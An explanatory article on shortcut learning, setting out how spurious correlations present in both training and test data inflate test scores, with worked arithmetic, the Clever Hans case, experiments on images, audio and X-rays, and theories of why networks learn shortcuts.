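# Shortcut learning: how shared spurious correlations inflate test performance

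## What is a shortcut, and what does a test score measure?

Shortcut learning is a failure in machine learning in which a model predicts the right answer from the wrong evidence. The model relies on a feature of the input that correlates with the answer in the data developers collected, but not where people use the model. In the usual example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a classifier can identify cows correctly by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such cases under one name, including networks that recognise a cow in a meadow but miss one on a beach.

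Ordinary testing tends to miss the problem because developers test a classifier on photographs they held back from the same collection. The cows in those photographs also stand on grass, so a classifier that relies on grass to identify cows still passes, and its score overstates how well it will do elsewhere.

### Development data, test data and the target population

Models of this kind learn from cases labelled with the answer the model should give, such as photographs paired with the name of the animal or X-rays paired with a diagnosis. Before training, the developer divides the labelled cases, usually at random, into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The training procedure uses the training set, normally the largest, to adjust the model's parameters. The developer trains several versions of the model, compares them on the validation set and keeps the best. The training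 and validation sets together are called the development data. The developer uses the test set only after settling on a final model, to estimate how well that model performs. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) writes that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", referring to this split.

Researchers withhold test cases from training because a model can do well on its training set by memorising it. Training error is therefore an optimistic estimate of error on new cases. Test error is an unbiased estimate, as Raschka notes in the lecture slides *Model Evaluation 2*, provided that the model and the test cases are chosen independently.

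Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this out as a step from one quantity to another. What the developer computes is the empirical error of a model f, its average loss over the n test cases:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input of test case i, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical error is simply one minus the accuracy. What the developer wants to know is the expected error:

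R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The expected error is the average loss over all the cases that the same distribution could produce, where a distribution fixes how often each combination of input and label occurs. Inferring the expected error from the empirical error is sound under three conditions. The test cases must be independent of the model, so they can't be used to train it. They must be drawn independently from the same distribution, which is called the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. And there must be enough of them. Lecturers at Princeton compare the remaining error to the error of an opinion poll. For a model with 90% accuracy on 1,000 test cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or just under one percentage point.

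A test score estimates performance on the distribution from which the test set came. When a random split puts the test set and the development data in the same distribution, the test is called i.i.d. That distribution may still differ from the target population, which is the cases on which people mean to use the model, with the frequencies and correlations found there. A bigger test set doesn't remove this difference. Adding a million photographs from the same collection would measure accuracy on that collection more precisely, but would still leave performance on beach photographs untested. Applying a score to the target population requires further assumptions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka ask researchers to state them and give evidence for each. People often take the match between test set and target population for granted. Geirhos and colleagues think that real settings rarely justify this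 i.i.d. assumption, and they quote Zoubin Ghahramani, who called it "the big lie in machine learning" on a panel in 2017.

Testing on new cases from the same source can reveal a better-known cause of inflated scores, fitting models to the test data, but it cannot reveal a shortcut. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes machine learning competitions in which teams submit model after model and see each one's score on the same hidden data. The teams can end up fitting their models to that particular sample, which breaks the condition of independence, and their scores would then fall on new cases from the same source. A shortcut breaks none of the three conditions. New photographs from the same source would contain the same grass, so the score would stay the same. That score correctly estimates performance on photographs from that source, but they are the wrong population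 to test on.

### An experiment with stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example in which they controlled every relevant feature. They made 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon on an otherwise empty canvas. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. Shape and location therefore each predicted the class perfectly.

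They trained a fully connected network on these images. In this design, each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, so the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel position. The network reached 100% accuracy in training and easily classified new images whose stars and moons were in the same quarters as in training. The researchers then tested it on 2,000 images in which either shape could appear anywhere, and its accuracy fell to 51.0%.

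A rule that uses only location would produce about that figure. A test image is aligned if its location points to the correct class, and conflicting if its location points to the wrong one. When locations are drawn at random, about half the images are aligned. The rule classifies only those images correctly, so its accuracy is about 50%. The standard error on 2,000 images is about 1.1 percentage points, so 51.0% is indistinguishable from guessing.

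A second network, trained on the same 4,000 images, scored 100% on both the training images and the rearranged ones. It was a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. This one then averaged the filters' output over all positions, which discarded almost all information about location. The training images evidently contained enough information to learn a rule that still works after the rearrangement. The experiment does not establish that the network learned shape, because the moons were smaller than the stars, and a rule that counts white pixels would also have scored 100% wherever the objects lay.

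Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort decision rules into four sets, each nested in the one before. The first set contains all possible rules, including useless ones such as "answer *star* whenever the image contains a white pixel", which labels every image a star. The second contains the rules that solve the training data. Some of these only overfit. For example, a table that lists the 4,000 training images with their labels is perfect in training but useless on a new image. Such rules fail an i.i.d. test. The third set contains the rules that solve both the training data and the i.i.d. test, including the rules based on shape, pixel count and location. No i.i.d. test, however large, can distinguish these three, because they give the same answer on every image made in the original way. The fourth set is the intended solution, which keeps working when the images change in ways that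 should not matter. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the i.i.d. test but fail after such a change.

Telling a shortcut from the intended solution requires an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, which uses data that differ systematically from the development data. Each test detects only rules that depend on what the tester varied. For example, randomising location reveals a rule based on location but not one based on counting pixels, and randomising size would do the reverse.

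Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder, which makes "intended" an imprecise basis for classifying solutions. People expect shape to decide because they classify by shape themselves. *Shortcuts*, an essay for general readers in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, says that location and shape are both valid solutions under the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer one over the other. The target population is a firmer standard than anyone's intention. If every star the model will ever meet lies in the top right or bottom left, relying on location does no harm.

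### Core and spurious features

A core feature is one whose relation to the label holds in both the development data and the target population. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the development data, but that correlation may not hold in the target population. Researchers disagree about how well the word "spurious" fits some of these features. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, so it scores well on an i.i.d. test and worse where the correlation changes.

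Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal version. Split the input into a core part c and a spurious part s, and let y be the label. Their two conditions, written as probabilities, are:

- in development: P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c)
- in deployment: P(y | c, s) = P(y | c)

In development, the spurious feature can improve a prediction even when the core feature is already known, but in deployment it adds nothing. Suppose a photograph is blurred and the animal's outline could be a cow or a large dog. Grass in the background helps identify the animal in the collected photographs, but not in deployment, where cows appear on any background.

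In a real example from their own field, they trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of the candidate solutions, so stretching the scale of the solutions' values while keeping their order cannot change which algorithm does better. It does change many of the features that the models received. A model with all the features reached an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching does not change reached 0.45 on both. The original test therefore gave the higher score to the model that is the worse choice for problems on other scales.

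The toy experiment with stars and moons falls outside this formal definition, which covers only spurious features that help a predictor beyond what the core feature can do. Shape alone determines the label there, so location adds no information once the shape is known, even in the training images, yet the network relied on it anyway. The wording about correlation covers shortcuts whether or not the spurious feature adds information, but the two cases need different explanations. Any procedure that minimises error on the development data would tend to use a spurious feature that adds information, while reliance on a redundant one must come from how the network learns.

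Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut, as Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observe in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. Some define a shortcut feature as one that fails when the distribution changes, some as one with no causal link to the label, and some as one that is brittle under small adversarial changes to the input. Failure under a changed distribution, whatever its cause, is the property that matters for interpreting a test score.

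Li and colleagues propose a measure that compares two features using pairs of inputs that differ in only one of them. In the location example, two stars, one in a quarter where training stars lay and one in a quarter where training moons lay, have the same label, but the location rule gives them different answers. A star and a moon in the same quarter have different labels, but the rule gives them the same answer. For each kind of pair, the measure subtracts the share of pairs with matching labels from the share with matching answers, which gives −1 for the two stars and +1 for the star and the moon. The shortcut bias is half the difference between these values, here (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the highest possible value. A shape rule has a bias of 0. The original training images contain neither kind of pair, because no star lay in a moon's quarter. An i.i.d. test set therefore contains neither kind,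 so the measure is undefined on the data that developers usually test on.

### Clever Hans

In an early and well-documented case, a horse named Hans was tested with the same cue present as in his training. Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, and appeared to add, read and name dates by tapping out numbers with his hoof. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men found no deliberate trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments he reports in *Clever Hans* (1911).

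Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, 98% of his answers were right if the questioner had seen the card and 8% if nobody had. For sums, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the problems knowing the totals. Pfungst then used large blinders to vary whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round them. He answered 72% of those correctly. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

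The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. Questioners bent forward a little after asking, to watch the hoof, and unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly at the right tap. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

Pfungst could only reconstruct how the habit arose. Von Osten had taught with wooden pins, balls and spoken numbers, which changed from lesson to lesson, and had rewarded the horse for stopping at the right count. Only his own movement of straightening up stayed the same, and it recurred at every exhibition. Strangers who knew the answer also bent and straightened, so changing the questioner did not remove the cue. Hans could therefore answer them while his master was away, which had been the most impressive evidence of his ability before Pfungst's tests because it seemed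 to rule out a private code.

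## How does a correlation shared by both splits inflate the score?

Developers who collect their data once and then split it run the same risk as the strangers who questioned Hans, because any correlation introduced during collection is already in the data before the split.

### How one correlation enters both splits

Some correlations exist before anyone collects data. Cows graze on grass and audiences laugh and clap at the same events, so photographs of cows often include grass and recordings of applause often include laughter.

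Some shared correlations come from how people gather and store the data. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined six collections used to train detectors of AI-generated images. In all six, the generated images were PNG files, a lossless format, while nearly all the natural photographs had gone through JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in the pixels. The researchers tested a detector trained on one of these collections, GenImage, on uncompressed photographs of real faces. It classified about 80% of them as natural. When they saved the same photographs as JPEGs, the figure rose to 95% with light compression and 100% with heavy compression, so the detector was relying partly on JPEG traces. GenImage's own validation images have the same difference in format, so a detector can score higher on them by spotting JPEGs.

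Researchers have since adapted. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), for example, compresses all of GenImage's generated images at the quality setting most common among the dataset's photographs. But using one file format throughout is not always enough. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 2,000 faces, half of them generated. All were JPEG files of the same dimensions, yet the file header alone separated the real faces from the generated ones.

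Pooling several sources can create a correlation that none of them had. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) merged collections of chest X-rays from different hospitals. Oedema (a build-up of fluid) appears in 26.0% of the 192,000 images in one collection and in 1.2% of the 100,000 in another. When these two are merged, the first supplies 66% of the images but about 98% of the oedema cases. Knowing which hospital took an X-ray therefore helps diagnose oedema only in the merged collection, and networks recognise the hospital easily.

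An annotator who has to write hundreds of sentences contradicting a given one may keep adding "not", and a model can then predict "contradiction" from that word. Software that generates cases from templates produces even more repetition. In algorithm selection, for instance, researchers use a suite of mathematical functions, each with many variants. Some evaluations split every function's variants between the training and test sets. Tanaka and colleagues report that Petelin and Cenikj showed this overestimates performance, because it measures how well a model identifies the function.

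A random split leaves these correlations in place because it ignores what each case contains, so aligned and conflicting cases have the same chance of landing in the test set. If 95% of 100,000 photographs are aligned, about 95% of a random 10,000 will be too, almost always to within half a percentage point. Won et al. (2025), in *SpurBreast*, write that researchers usually split at random "in order to prevent spurious correlations from arising". Random splitting does prevent systematic differences between the training and test sets, but for the same reason, a correlation that runs through the whole collection enters both at full strength.

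### The size of the overestimate

Let p be the share of aligned cases in some set of data, a the model's accuracy on aligned cases and c its accuracy on conflicting ones. Overall accuracy is the weighted average:

accuracy = pa + (1 − p)c

The test set and the target population may have different shares, p_test and p_target. If the model is as accurate on each kind of case in the target as in the test, a and c are the same in both. Subtracting the target accuracy from the test score then leaves:

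overestimate = (p_test − p_target)(a − c)

The shared correlation inflates the score only when the model relies on the spurious feature and aligned cases are more common in the test set than in the target population. A model that does not use the feature is equally accurate on aligned and conflicting cases (a = c), so its score is right however strong the correlation is. A model that relies on the feature also gets an accurate score if the target population has the same share of aligned cases as the test set. If the target population has a larger share, the score is too low.

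Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and in the collected data most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The classifier gets 98% of the cases that fit this pattern (aligned cases) right, but only 40% of those that go against it (conflicting cases). If 95% of the test cases are aligned, its test accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%. In a target population where half the cases are aligned, its accuracy is 69.0%, so the test overestimates it by 26.1 points. Where only 10% are aligned, its accuracy is 45.8% and the overestimate is 49.3 points.

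The average score doesn't show which test cases the classifier gets wrong. Among 10,000 test cases, it gets 190 of the 9,500 aligned cases wrong and 300 of the 500 conflicting ones. Conflicting cases make up 5% of the test set and 61% of the errors, but the total is still only 490 errors.

An accuracy of 40% is worse than guessing between two classes, which can happen because the background in a conflicting case points to the wrong answer. Real models do score this low. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six networks to classify faces as male or female, using images in which hair colour was correlated with the label. Average accuracy was 99.1% on images with the same pairing and 28.3% on images with the pairing reversed. The first test contained only aligned cases and the second only conflicting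 ones, so the results measure a and c directly. If those accuracies held, average accuracy would be 63.7% on a population with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting cases.

The assumption that a and c carry over to the target can fail because each is an average over several kinds of case. For example, cows on grass and camels on sand both count as aligned, so if the classifier is better at one than the other, a will change with the proportion of cows. A difference between a and c also doesn't prove that the model relies on the background, since animals in unusual places might be harder to see.

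### Why more test data and cross-validation do not help

With 10,000 test cases, the 95% confidence interval around the score of 95.1% is about ±0.4 points, or 94.7% to 95.5%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for a change in the share of aligned cases, and the target accuracies of 69.0% and 45.8% are far outside it. Testing more cases from the same collection would only narrow the interval around 95.1%.

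Cross-validation does not remove this inflation. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer randomly divides the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Averaging the five scores makes the result depend less on any one split. But each part has about the same share of aligned cases as the whole collection, so all five scores are too high for the same reason.

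*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this inflation can be. It describes a classifier trained to distinguish normal X-rays from those showing pneumonia in a public collection of children's chest X-rays. The classifier received no pixels, only file properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. In five-fold cross-validation within the collection's training images, its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the two classes) was 0.992. On the collection's separate test set, it was 0.496, which is no better than guessing. The files of the two classes evidently differed in the training images in a way that did not hold in the test images.

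Some researchers have pooled the supplied training and test images and split them again, which puts the same file differences in both the new training set and the new test set. Vangala and colleagues cite two such studies, with accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%, whereas a strong network of their own reached 85.8% on the original test set. The file differences may not explain this gap, because the studies also differ in models and methods, and a network that takes pixels as input may not use the file differences at all.

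### The effect on choosing a model

An inflated score can also lead a developer to choose the worse of two models. Suppose a second classifier ignores the background and gets 92% of both aligned and conflicting cases right. It scores 92.0% on the shared test, below the first classifier's 95.1%. In the target population with half the cases aligned, it still scores 92.0%, while the first classifier scores 69.0%.

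The two classifiers are equally accurate when 40 + 58p = 92, so p = 52/58, or about 90%. Above that share the shortcut is the better choice, and below it the second classifier is. The shared test therefore leads to the right choice only if p is above 90% in both the test and the target, or below 90% in both. A significance test would not expose the mistake, because a lead of 3.1 points on 10,000 cases is far larger than sampling error. The developer would probably never run the second classifier on the test set, because it would already have scored lower on the validation set, which comes from the same split.

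Measured results show the same reversal. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) studies models that predict which of two answers people prefer. Adding training pairs labelled as ties made the models rely less on spurious features. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2% on data with the original correlation, but rose from 71.0% to 81.1% on data where the spurious features carried no information. A developer who saw only the 1.8-point loss would reject a change that raised accuracy by 10.1 points on data without the correlation. Tanaka and colleagues' stretched optimisation problems reversed the ranking of two models in the same way.

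Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for this trade-off in datasets that researchers commonly use to study distribution shift. After finding it in one dataset, they trained standard models on five more and recorded accuracy after every pass through the training data. In four of the five, accuracy on the original and shifted distributions moved in opposite directions to some extent. Using accuracy on the original distribution to decide when to stop training could therefore also pick the wrong version of a single model for the shifted distribution.

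Earlier large studies had mostly found that the two accuracies rise together, and one reported no trade-off. Teney and colleagues attributed this to the choice of models, because those studies compared many architectures but few stages of training. When Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for a fixed number of passes and plotted them together, the inverse pattern disappeared from their own results.

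Models often keep their ranking when the distribution changes. In the face experiment by Hu and colleagues, the ranking of six networks on the shared test almost matched their ranking under a less extreme change, but when the pairing of hair colour and label was reversed, the network with the lowest shared-test score came second. The arithmetic predicts this agreement if a mild change leaves the target on the same side of the tie. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) also concludes that a changed distribution does not necessarily break selection on validation data. The validation ranking carried over moderately to strongly on its molecular tasks, but so poorly on one protein task that, by several measures, choosing a model by its number of parameters worked better.

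Comparing models on the conflicting cases alone would reveal a reversal in their ranking, but a validation set that shares the correlation contains few of these cases. In one experiment in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the validation set had only two cases from the rarest group. A poor model could get both right by chance and win the comparison.

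### An experiment with background sounds

In a September 2026 experiment with audio classifiers, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes varied the training data and the test data separately, which is not possible in most studies of real collections. The experiment, reported in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, required models with known shortcuts to test a method of detecting them. The researchers chose five target sounds from a collection of labelled recordings and paired each with a background sound that naturally occurs with it, such as laughter with applause.

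For each pair, the researchers built two versions of a five-class data set, with 500 clips per class. In the spurious version, laughter occurred in every applause clip and in no clip from the other four classes. In the clean version, no clip contained laughter. The clips from the other four classes were identical in both versions. They trained one network on each version, ten in all, and tested each network on both versions, with about 50 test clips per class. The score is the mean of the share of target clips that the network recognised and the share of other clips that it correctly classed as something else.

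| Target and background | Trained clean, tested clean | Trained clean, tested spurious | Trained spurious, tested spurious | Trained spurious, tested clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.899 | 0.801 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Bird, wind | 0.762 | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car, male speech | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.847 | 0.579 |
| Dog, clock | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.797 |

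The network that learned liquid sounds with a woman speaking over them scored 0.847 on a test with the same correlation. This was slightly higher than the clean-trained network's score on its own test, so a developer who had only the spurious version would have seen nothing wrong. When the voice was removed, the score fell to 0.579. Only the liquid clips had changed, so they accounted for the whole drop. They count for half of the mean, so the share of them that the network recognised fell twice as far as the score, by about 54 percentage points, or some 27 clips out of 50.

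Scores also fell significantly for applause, birds and cars. However, the two versions contain different recordings of the target sound, so one set may be easier. The clean-trained networks' scores help check this, because those networks could not have learned the background as a cue. They did equally well on both sets of liquid clips, so difficulty does not explain the fall for liquid. For birds, the clean-trained network scored 0.083 higher on the clips with wind, which could account for nearly half of the other network's fall of 0.176. For applause, the clean-trained network scored lower on the clips with laughter, so the other network's fall of 0.075 probably understates how much it relied on laughter. These comparisons are rough because each score comes from a single trained network and has a 95% interval of about ±0.04 to ±0.08.

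Dogs with a ticking clock were the exception. The clock predicted the class as perfectly as the other backgrounds did, but removing it changed the score only from 0.791 to 0.797, well within chance (p = 0.433). Bolaños and colleagues treat this pair as a negative control, where their detection method should find no shortcut, and it found none. They chose it as a control after seeing the result, so it is weaker evidence than a control planned in advance. The pair still illustrates that training and test data can share a correlation without inflating the score, which is the case where a and c are about equal.

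### Other causes of a misleading score

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation practice, notes that repeated use of the same development and test sets can cause overfitting. Testing on new cases from the same source reveals this overfitting, but not a shortcut.

Data leakage gives the model information during development that it will not have in use. Sometimes the information is a feature that stands in for the label, as when a model meant to predict train delays before departure is given the number of minutes each train was late. Grass, by contrast, is still visible when people use the cow classifier, and only its relation to the label has changed.

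Leakage also occurs when a random split puts closely related cases on both sides. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) found that about 61% of test rows in two collections of purchase records had item text that already appeared in training. Splitting by group, so that repeats stayed together, reduced this to zero. The cases need not be identical. For example, lines of code that a programmer adds in the same change tend to be deleted together. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) tests models that predict which lines programmers will delete sooner. The models ranked pairs of lines correctly 83% of the time when the researchers split the data by file, but about 75% when they kept all the lines from each change together.

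Some researchers also call this shortcut learning. *Refnd* (2026) uses the term for models that predict how strongly a peptide (a short protein) acts against microbes. In a random split, most test peptides closely resembled one in the training set. A neural network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.664 with the measured values under random splits, but in one such split only 0.498 on test peptides with no close relative in training. Keeping related cases together removes this kind of leakage, but it doesn't remove a correlation shared by both halves. Even if all photographs of each cow were kept together, both halves would still show cows on grass. The two problems overlap when the spurious feature varies by group. If each farm has its own background, for example, holding out whole farms tests for both.

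Contamination means that test cases or copies of them have entered the training data, for example because someone posted a benchmark's questions and answers on a website from which developers later gathered text. The model can then recall the answers. New questions by the same writers would lower a contaminated score, but not a score that came from those writers' habits.

A shortcut inflates the score through correct answers, so marking them again with a corrected scorer does not lower the score. A faulty scorer, by contrast, inflates the score by giving credit for wrong answers. For example, a programming test that checks only two inputs will pass a program that merely stores the two expected outputs. Correcting the scorer and marking the same answers again removes this kind of inflation.

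Finally, the target population may simply be harder. Blurred photographs could lower accuracy on every kind of case, including for a model that ignores the background. If a′ and c′ are the accuracies on aligned and conflicting cases in the target, the full difference between the test score and the target accuracy is:

(p_test − p_target)(a − c) + p_target(a − a′) + (1 − p_target)(c − c′)

The first term is the overestimate from the changed share of aligned cases, and the other two measure the loss of accuracy within each kind of case. Suppose that half the target cases are aligned and that blur lowers the first classifier's accuracies from 98% and 40% to 93% and 35%. Its accuracy in the target is then 64.0%, which is 31.1 points below its score. The changed share accounts for 26.1 of those points and the blur for 5.0. Separating the two effects requires labelled target cases of both kinds,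 because blur alone could have caused the same total drop.

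## Why do models use a shortcut when a correct rule is available?

Some models rely on a spurious feature because the core feature is too noisy to determine the label. Others, like the network that sorted stars and moons by location, do so even though the core feature alone would give perfect accuracy. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the second case.

### When the core feature is noisy

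Suppose that in the collected data the core feature indicates the correct label in 80% of cases and the spurious feature in 90%, and that their errors are independent within each class. Only the spurious feature is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and only the core feature is right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. When the two disagree, the spurious feature is therefore more likely to be right, so the most accurate rule for these data always follows it. That rule is right in 90% of cases, compared with 80% for a rule based on the core feature. In a population where the spurious feature is right only 10% of the time, the accuracy of the spurious-feature rule falls to 10%, while that of the core-feature rule stays at 80%.

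Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that many earlier theories explained shortcuts by assuming that the core feature only partly predicts the label. In that case, the shortcut is not a failure of training, and more data from the same source would only bring the model closer to the rule that follows the spurious feature.

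### When the core feature determines the label

That explanation doesn't work for two image collections that researchers often use to study shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures of birds placed on new backgrounds. In the usual training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. The bird's body and the hair colour determine the labels, so the background and the person's gender add no further information. The most accurate rule for the development data ignores them, and it would stay just as accurate if only the correlation changed.

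Explanations of why networks miss this rule start from the way they learn. A network that separates two classes, numbered +1 and −1, outputs a number f(x), and the sign of that number is its answer. The margin on a case is the label times the output, y·f(x). It is positive when the answer is right, and a larger margin means that the output would have to change more before the answer became wrong. Training usually minimises the average of a loss called cross-entropy, which for two classes is

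log(1 + e^(−margin))

Gradient descent lowers the average loss in many small steps, each changing the weights in the direction that lowers it fastest. A case's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but about 0.007 at a margin of 5, roughly 75 times less. Cases that the network already classifies correctly by a wide margin therefore have almost no influence on what it learns next. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins even after every answer is right.

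### What the network learns first

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple relations before complicated ones. The average colour of a background is a weighted sum of pixel values, while recognising a bird's outline takes several layers of processing. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2020 proof by Shah and colleagues that a neural network learns a linear function before a nonlinear one during its first pass through the data. Puli and colleagues object that this describes only the start of training and doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the more predictive feature later, or why it would favour one linear feature over another.

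Gradient starvation, a hypothesis proposed by Pezeshki and colleagues in 2021, concerns the later stages of training. Suppose the network has learned to use the background. As its margins on the aligned cases grow, the gradients from those cases shrink to almost nothing. The network could still have learned to recognise birds from these images, but they now barely change its weights. Only the conflicting cases still produce large gradients, and there are few of them.

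*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that both effects occur together in one small network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number is informative without the other, so no linear rule can capture this relation. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a small share λ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger.

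The proof follows two parts of each unit's weights, one that responds to the spurious number and one that helps compute XOR. Early in training, both parts grow roughly in proportion to their own size. But the spurious part also gets a constant push that is larger by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs, so with 10,000 inputs it would be about 100 times larger. The network's answer soon equals the spurious number on nearly every example. The large margins on the aligned cases then nearly stop the XOR part from growing. As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned cases and 0% on conflicting ones. This happens even with enough data for the same network to learn XOR if the spurious correlation were absent.

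The proof applies only when the share of conflicting cases shrinks towards zero as d grows. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough fixed share, the network eventually learned XOR, the core feature, but kept the spurious feature in a separate group of units. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified version with a single unit, where the XOR part grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ) and λ is the share of conflicting cases. The rate is 0.40 when 10% of cases are conflicting and less than a quarter of that, 0.09, when 1% are.

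### Skews in the training data

Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because networks also rely on spurious features when the core feature is just as simple. Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks in which a linear rule based on the core feature classifies every case correctly. They started with the smallest such dataset, whose four distinct points represent cows and camels, each on grass or sand. The core feature c (the animal) equals the label, +1 or −1. The spurious feature s (the background) is also +1 or −1 and usually matches the label.

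Many linear rules separate the two classes. Gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training cases. Among all the rules that give every training case a margin of at least 1, this classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights.

On the four points, the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. Let the output be w_c·c + w_s·s. The margin is w_c + w_s on aligned cases and w_c − w_s on conflicting ones. Both must be at least 1, and adding the two conditions gives w_c ≥ 1, so the smallest weights are w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. The number of aligned cases doesn't affect this result, which holds even if 99.9% of the cows stand on grass, provided that at least one conflicting case is present. Yet real classifiers do rely on such correlations, which Nagarajan and colleagues attribute to two properties of real training that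 they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

Geometric skew arises because images of the same class, such as cows, vary. When researchers fitted max-margin classifiers to images of handwritten digits, the weights had to get larger as the number of training images rose. They observed this but did not prove it, and they suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases. Classifying every image by its core features therefore takes large weights. A classifier can use smaller weights if it relies on the spurious feature for the many images where that feature matches the label, and uses the core features only to fit the few where it doesn't. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights, so it combines the features in this way.

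They also derived limits on how much it does so. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the conflicting cases by core features alone, divided by the size needed to classify all cases that way. If the spurious feature is +1 or −1, its weight w_s satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

When r = 0.04, for example, w_s is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, so a case that had a margin of 1 is misclassified. As the correlation weakens, r approaches 1 and w_s approaches zero, because its upper limit does.

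Statistical skew appears even on the four points, because gradient descent runs for a finite time. At the start all margins are zero, so every case contributes equally to the gradient. If 90% of cases are aligned, the first step adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the spurious weight for every 1 it adds to the core weight. Later steps undo this, because each conflicting case has a smaller margin and so contributes more than an aligned one. But all contributions shrink as the margins grow, and the spurious feature's relative influence falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that influence requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000. The correction is slower when the correlation is stronger.

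To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a training set with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images, then duplicated the aligned ones until they outnumbered the conflicting ones 10 to 1. Copies add no new points, so the geometry stays the same. The networks trained with the copies still lost more accuracy than networks trained without them when the spurious feature changed, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

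### A preference for large margins

Puli and colleagues found a linear task in which even very long training does not remove the shortcut. Each case consists of 300 numbers. One is the core feature, which is the label itself, so a rule that used only this number would always be right. Another is the spurious feature, which is +10 or −10. The other 298 are random noise. They drew 1,000 training cases from a distribution in which the spurious feature's sign matches the label 90% of the time, and 1,000 test cases from one in which it matches 10% of the time.

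After 50,000 passes through the data, the linear model classified all of the training cases correctly but less than 40% of the test cases. It classified about 90% of the aligned test cases correctly and about 30% of the conflicting ones. The training loss was around one billionth, so training had not stalled before reaching a better solution.

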